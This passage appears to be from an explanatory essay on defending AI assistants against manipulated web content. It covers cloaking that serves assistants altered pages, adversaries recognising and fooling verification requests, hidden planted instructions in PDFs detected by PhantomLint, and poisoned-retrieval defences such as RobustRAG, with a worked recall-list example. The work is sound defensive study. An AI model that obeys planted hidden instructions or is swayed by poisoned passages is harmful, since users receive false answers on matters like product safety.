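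Some false alarms came from pages that failed to load or that their owners had edited between fetches. Others occurred because some crawlers received Cloudflare's security check instead of the page. A few of the supposedly honest sites did carry cloaked advertisements, so the true rate of false alarms was a little lower than 0.9%.

An assistant could avoid many false alarms by comparing only the fact it needs. Two copies of the magazine's recall list may have different advertisements and menus, but the parent only needs to know whether both include the pressure cooker.

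Fetching every page 33 times would be far too slow and expensive for everyday questions. Invernizzi and colleagues found that a desktop browser, a mobile browser and Google's crawler were enough for a basic system, though it missed about twice as many cloaked pages as the full system.

An AI company could also compare copies for a random sample of the pages its assistants read, say 1%. If an adversary altered a page for 1,000 readers, the company would almost certainly check at least one altered copy. If the adversary altered it for only ten, the chance would be about 10%. Random checks therefore work well against a channel operator who deceives many people, but poorly against an attack on a few.

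### When the adversary recognises the checker

A comparison can reveal cloaking only if the two requests receive different versions. Suppose the parent's assistant gets a recall list that omits the cooker, and the AI company sends a second request that is made to look as if it comes from an ordinary browser. If the adversary recognises the company's network address, it can send the shortened list again. The copies then match, which makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer than it would have been without the check.

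A website operator can realistically use network addresses to identify the readers it wants to deceive. Invernizzi and colleagues obtained ten cloaking programs that sold for between $167 and $13,188, and four of them came with lists of addresses to deceive. One list cost $350 a year and covered 54,166 addresses, mainly belonging to search engines. Its sellers updated it twice a day and encouraged customers to report their visitors' addresses, which helped the sellers spot new crawlers. Another list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of security companies and universities.

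A hostile delivery network would be even harder to fool than a website owner with one of these programs, because it already distinguishes human visitors from automated ones. It could also detect two requests for the same obscure page arriving seconds apart.

Real users' browsers can check what a site shows people without the disguise a crawler would need. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed that a search engine attach to each search result a fingerprint of the page its crawler saw, so that the user's browser could compare it with the page it received. Alternatively, browsers could send anonymous fingerprints to the search engine. An AI company could use similar reports to check what its assistants receive. The company would have to exclude private pages, and dishonest users could send false reports to discredit an honest site. To counter false reports, the researchers suggested relying on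 the majority, which works less well for pages with few visitors.

Even a perfect disguise doesn't help if the adversary gives everyone the same false page, because the copies will all match. However, the publisher or a reader is then more likely to notice.

### Two precedents from website certificates

The companies that issue website certificates already make comparisons of this kind. They must first confirm that the applicant controls the web address, for example by asking the applicant to post a random value on the site and then fetching it. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the issuer can redirect that fetch to their own server and obtain a certificate for someone else's site. According to Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry*, one such attack led to direct losses of about $2 million.

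Issuers now repeat the check from several places. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) records that issuers and browser makers approved the rule requiring this with no votes against, and that some issuers were already repeating the check for millions of certificates a day. Open MPIC's *What is MPIC?* says the checks became compulsory in March 2025, and since September 2025 issuers have had to withhold a certificate if the checks fail. SwissSign, an issuer, gives the minimum number of additional locations as two at first and five from December 2026.

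The method works because the attacks it targets are local. Someone who can divert traffic near one checker usually can't do so near all the others, even if they can identify them all. The checkers also know exactly what value to expect, so they don't have to decide whether a difference is innocent. Someone checking a recall list doesn't know in advance what it should say. A delivery network can also give the same false answer in Zurich and Tokyo, because it runs the servers in both places.

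The other precedent is certificate transparency, which helps people discover certificates that an issuer should not have granted. Certificates go into public logs that allow additions but no deletions, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari help enforce the system. According to the Certificate Transparency website, a site's owner can ask a monitoring service to alert them whenever a certificate for their address appears. SSL Insights' *Certificate Transparency Logs Explained* reports that Google's engineers found unauthorised certificates for Google addresses this way in 2015, from an issuer that was part of Symantec's business.

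The logs make it riskier to issue a bad certificate, though they do not prevent it. As the blog Educated Guesswork explains, much of their value comes from the threat that browsers will stop trusting the issuer. Browsers stopped trusting Symantec in stages between 2016 and 2018, after a series of operational problems.

A similar log for recall lists would hold a fingerprint of every version the magazine published. The assistant could check whether its copy was in the log, and the magazine could watch for entries it had not made. Both would also have to trust the log's operator, who could show each of them a different version of the log. An older explanation from Certificate Transparency describes how people who watch a log can address this problem by exchanging information about what they have seen.

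### What a person sees and what the model reads

An assistant can look for hidden text in a file without contacting anyone else, so the adversary has no chance to recognise the checker. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) traces several kinds of hidden instruction to the same cause, a difference between the text that software extracts from a document and the text displayed.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for this difference in PDFs and web pages. The tool searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known planted instructions. When it finds one, it makes a picture of the part of the page where the passage should appear and runs character-recognition software on it. If the software doesn't find the suspicious words in the picture, the tool reports them as hidden.

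Murray collected 113 real documents with hidden instructions, mostly CVs and research papers, and the tool found the instructions in all of them. It did not flag six documents in which the instructions were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted for ICML 2025, it flagged three, all wrongly. Non-English letters caused two of the errors, and very small print caused the third.

The perfect score probably overstates how well the tool would do against a careful attacker. Murray found most of the documents by searching for well-known phrases, some of which were also on the tool's list. The ICML test measured false alarms but not how many hidden instructions the tool missed, because nobody had checked the other 3,254 papers by hand.

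PhantomLint is also designed to find instructions, so it would ignore a hidden sentence that stated a wrong model number. Reporting every difference would catch such sentences, but it would also flag many legitimate pages, because web pages contain text that is not displayed by default, such as picture descriptions for blind readers, menus that open only when clicked, summaries for search engines and copyright notices for crawlers. Character recognition also makes mistakes, which would matter far more if the tool applied it to every line.

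A thorough comparison would have to check for content that only the model receives and content that only a person sees. PhantomLint looks for words that the model gets and a person doesn't, and it ignores numbers, so it would miss a warning that a converter had dropped and the mismatched totals in Li's spreadsheet.

The tool took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. A conference or an employer could accept that delay, but someone waiting for a chatbot's answer probably would not. A company could check popular documents in advance and store the results.

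A match between the picture and the text shows only that a person looking at that copy would see the same words. If a delivery network removes the cooker from the assistant's copy of the list, it will be missing from both the text and the picture. To detect the change, the assistant needs a copy from another visitor or information from another source.

### Answering from each passage alone

When a model reads ten passages together, one false passage can influence how it interprets the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a method called RobustRAG. For the parent's question, it would work as follows:

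1. The system retrieves ten passages and gives each one to the model separately. The model answers from that passage alone or says that it doesn't know.
2. The system combines the answers. If the only possible answers are "recalled" and "not recalled", it counts votes.
3. For short answers in free text, it counts the important words instead, and counts each word only once per answer so that a false passage can't gain influence by repeating itself. The model then writes a final answer from the most common words, without seeing the passages again.
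4. For longer texts, the system averages the model's predictions for each next word across the passages, which limits how far any one passage can shift the result.

The guarantee is easiest to see with votes. Suppose that nine honest passages produce six votes for "recalled", two for "not recalled" and one "I don't know". The tenth passage is false. Whatever it contains, it can add only one vote for "not recalled", so the correct answer still wins by six to three. In general:

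the answer is safe if its lead among the honest passages > number of false passages

This version of the rule applies to an attacker who adds passages. A channel operator who alters existing passages is more dangerous, because changing one from "recalled" to "not recalled" removes a vote for the correct answer and adds one for the wrong answer.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, with one false passage in ten. The method guaranteed a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, whatever the false passage contained. Without an attack, the models correctly answered 78% to 81% of multiple-choice questions and 53% to 71% of short-answer questions. The guarantee covers fewer short-answer questions because the system must allow for every combination of words that an attacker could insert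 into the final step.

Real attacks did less damage than the worst case. Against two known kinds of attack, models using RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without it. RobustRAG made answering 1.16 to 3.65 times slower.

The guarantee is measured on test questions, and calculating it requires the correct answer, so a user would not receive a certificate with each reply. It falls to zero when five of the ten passages are false. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably from passages alone unless the useful honest ones outnumbered the false ones. They expect few false passages because they assume the search engine is trustworthy, but this assumption fails if the adversary runs the search index.

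### Later ways of finding the majority

RobustRAG discards a lot of information when it reduces passages to votes or keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage alone, but then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. The system keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the first model their full text. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

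This helped most with long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies from ten passages, one of them hostile, the method scored 78 to 79 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 60 to 61. Without an attack, the scores were 80 and 61. The mathematical guarantee holds with up to a fifth of the passages false, provided the second model rarely misjudges contradictions. Shen and colleagues exclude attacks on the search company's own systems. An adversary who controlled the ranking could put false passages first and win every tie.

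*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small combinations of passages instead of single ones, and chooses a combination close in meaning to more than half of the others. On one set of questions with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the attacker's answer appeared 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly. The method guarantees a limit on how far false passages can shift the meaning of the selected material, but it does not guarantee a correct answer.

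The guarantee also requires more than half of the combinations to be free of false passages. With ten passages, two of them false, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, or 62%. With three false passages, only 21 pairs are clean, or 47%, so the guarantee no longer applies even though false passages are still a minority.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate small model to measure how each passage changes that model's representation of the question, then discards passages whose effect differs from that of the majority. When one passage in ten was false, the attacker's answer appeared in 3% to 11% of cases with RAGSentinel and 3% to 40% with RobustRAG, across three models, three sets of questions and three kinds of attack. RAGSentinel took about one second per question and RobustRAG about three.

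Without an attack, this protection reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy on one set of web questions from 86% to 72%. When four or more of the ten passages were false, wrong answers chosen by the attacker outnumbered correct ones. Quan and colleagues also warn that the filter can discard accurate passages and leave the user with a confident but false answer and no sign that anything has failed.

These methods improve on giving a model every passage at once, particularly against an outsider who gets one or two pages into the search results. The published tests mostly used small models, so their exact rates may not apply to the best assistants of late 2026, but the methods need an honest majority whichever model is used.

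### Five sources and one channel

Suppose the assistant asks five independent sources whether the cooker has been recalled. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and the assistant accepts the majority answer. For the majority to be wrong, at least three sources must be wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%, so consulting five sources is far better than trusting one.

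Now suppose that all five answers pass through the same delivery network, converter or router, and that an adversary controls it 2% of the time. During that 2%, all five answers are wrong. For the remaining 98% of the time, the earlier calculation applies:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.028

The chance of a wrong majority is now about 2.8%, more than three times as high. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of sources. In its last column, each source has its own channel with a separate 2% chance of being under an adversary's control, and all the adversaries tell the same lie.

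| Sources | No hostile channel | One shared channel | Separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Consulting more sources keeps reducing the risk when they arrive through separate channels, but it can't bring the risk below 2% when they share one. Going from five sources to nine nearly doubles the reading and lowers the risk by only 0.7 percentage points.

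An assistant would therefore do better to get some of its answers by another route. If only two of the five sources used the shared channel, and the other three came by routes no adversary controlled, the chance of a wrong majority would be about 1.4%. If three used it, the chance would still be 2.8%, because the adversary would control a majority on its own.

Finding separate routes can be hard. Five websites may use five delivery networks, but their pages may still go through one converter or router. Using several AI agents doesn't solve this either. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) notes that agents that share the same corrupted material can reinforce its errors.

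Some defences compare retrieved passages with what the model already knows, which did not come through the channels it is using now. Tan et al. and Quan et al. both point out that this works badly when the model knows little about the subject. It would not help with a product recall announced last week, for example.

### Copies and lone reports

The calculation also assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If three of the five articles copy the same news agency report, which can happen without anyone acting dishonestly, that report determines the majority answer. The chance of a wrong answer is then 10%, the same as if the assistant had read only one article.

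Dishonest publishers can produce copies deliberately. If an assistant counted each of the Pravda network's domains as a source, one operation would count as many sources. The assistant could instead count all articles with the same owner or original source as one. It would still miss some copies, because a language model can easily reword an article and the owner can use different names. Quan and colleagues warn that an attacker can write false documents that agree with one another and closely resemble the honest ones.

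Voting can also suppress a true report that only one source has published. Suppose the magazine adds the cooker to its list, but four older articles still describe it as safe. A system that uses a majority vote would tell the parent that the cooker is safe, although the magazine is right and nobody has tampered with anything. RobustRAG reduces this problem when the older pages don't discuss recalls, because the model can answer "I don't know" from them. It doesn't help when those pages contain an outdated claim.

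Always preferring the newest page would be risky too. Tan and colleagues describe an attack, CorruptRAG, in which false text presents the correct answer as outdated and offers a made-up replacement. Xiang and colleagues leave dates and search rankings out of their method because attackers can manipulate both.

Whether a source is likely to have direct knowledge matters more than how many sources agree. For a recall, the manufacturer's notice or a regulator's database should count for more than any number of shopping guides, and the assistant should try to get that notice or database entry through a different channel from the one that delivered the disputed page. If the assistant can't settle the disagreement, it should report it. "One consumer magazine listed this cooker as recalled on Tuesday, but four older articles call it safe" is more useful to the parent than the majority answer alone.

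This means an attacker could easily cause a false alarm by inventing a single recall. But a false alarm might only leave the parent without a cooker until they can check with the manufacturer, while a missed recall could leave them using a dangerous one. For a question such as whether a politician took a bribe, repeating one unsupported claim could do serious harm, so the assistant should require stronger evidence before mentioning it.
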